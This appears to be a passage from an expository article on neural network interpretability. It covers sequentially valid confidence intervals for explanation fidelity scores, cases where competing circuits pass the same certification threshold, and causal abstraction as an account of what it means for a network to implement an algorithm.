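Most scores for explanations are averages over a sample, and researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid under that procedure. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The quantity they cover is

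$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

where $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1, $\mathcal{D}$ is the chosen population of inputs, and $\Pi$ is the chosen population of interventions. The guarantee concerns the average over those populations, so a certified explanation could still fail every time on a rare kind of input.

Changing $\Pi$, the distribution of interventions, changes the claim being tested. Asiaee simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then used interchange interventions to compare it with the original. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement above 90%. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%.

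Certifying one explanation also doesn't rule out others. Using 102 samples, Asiaee certified that restoring a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the correct name on the indirect-object task. A circuit of only three heads passed the same threshold with 110 samples. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating a score, but doesn't determine whether the explanation captures the right causal structure.

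### What it takes to implement a computation

Whether there is a single right explanation depends partly on what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues argue that a network implements an algorithm exactly when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, after an allowed change in how we divide the network into variables. Their main argument is that computational explanations are causal, so we should be able to use them to work out what would have happened if some step had gone differently. Causal abstraction guarantees that what we work out from the algorithm is correct. It also lets an experimenter change one step without disturbing the others.

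Several explanations can pass the same test largely because the test allows changes of variables. In the earlier task with two pairs of objects, the natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. A circuit could instead compute the answer directly from all four objects, and separately store whether the first pair matches without ever using that value. We can define a new variable that is true when the stored value equals the answer. This variable is true exactly when the second pair matches, so under the new description the circuit implements the natural algorithm.

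But overwriting the stored value does not change the answer. To change the first step of the supposed algorithm, the experimenter has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer. The circuit therefore counts as implementing the algorithm if any edit is allowed, but not if only stored values can be edited.

Geiger and colleagues count even these cases as implementation, because the description gives the experimenter control, but they expect a good explanation to also predict behavior on new kinds of input. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the natural algorithm, we would expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. The contrived description doesn't support a similar prediction about the circuit.

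They also connect the choice to what a state represents. On the account they use, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can sometimes be wrong. The last condition is a problem for exact tests. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair matches the network perfectly, but the network's state is never wrong about what that algorithm computes. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, which matches the network less well.
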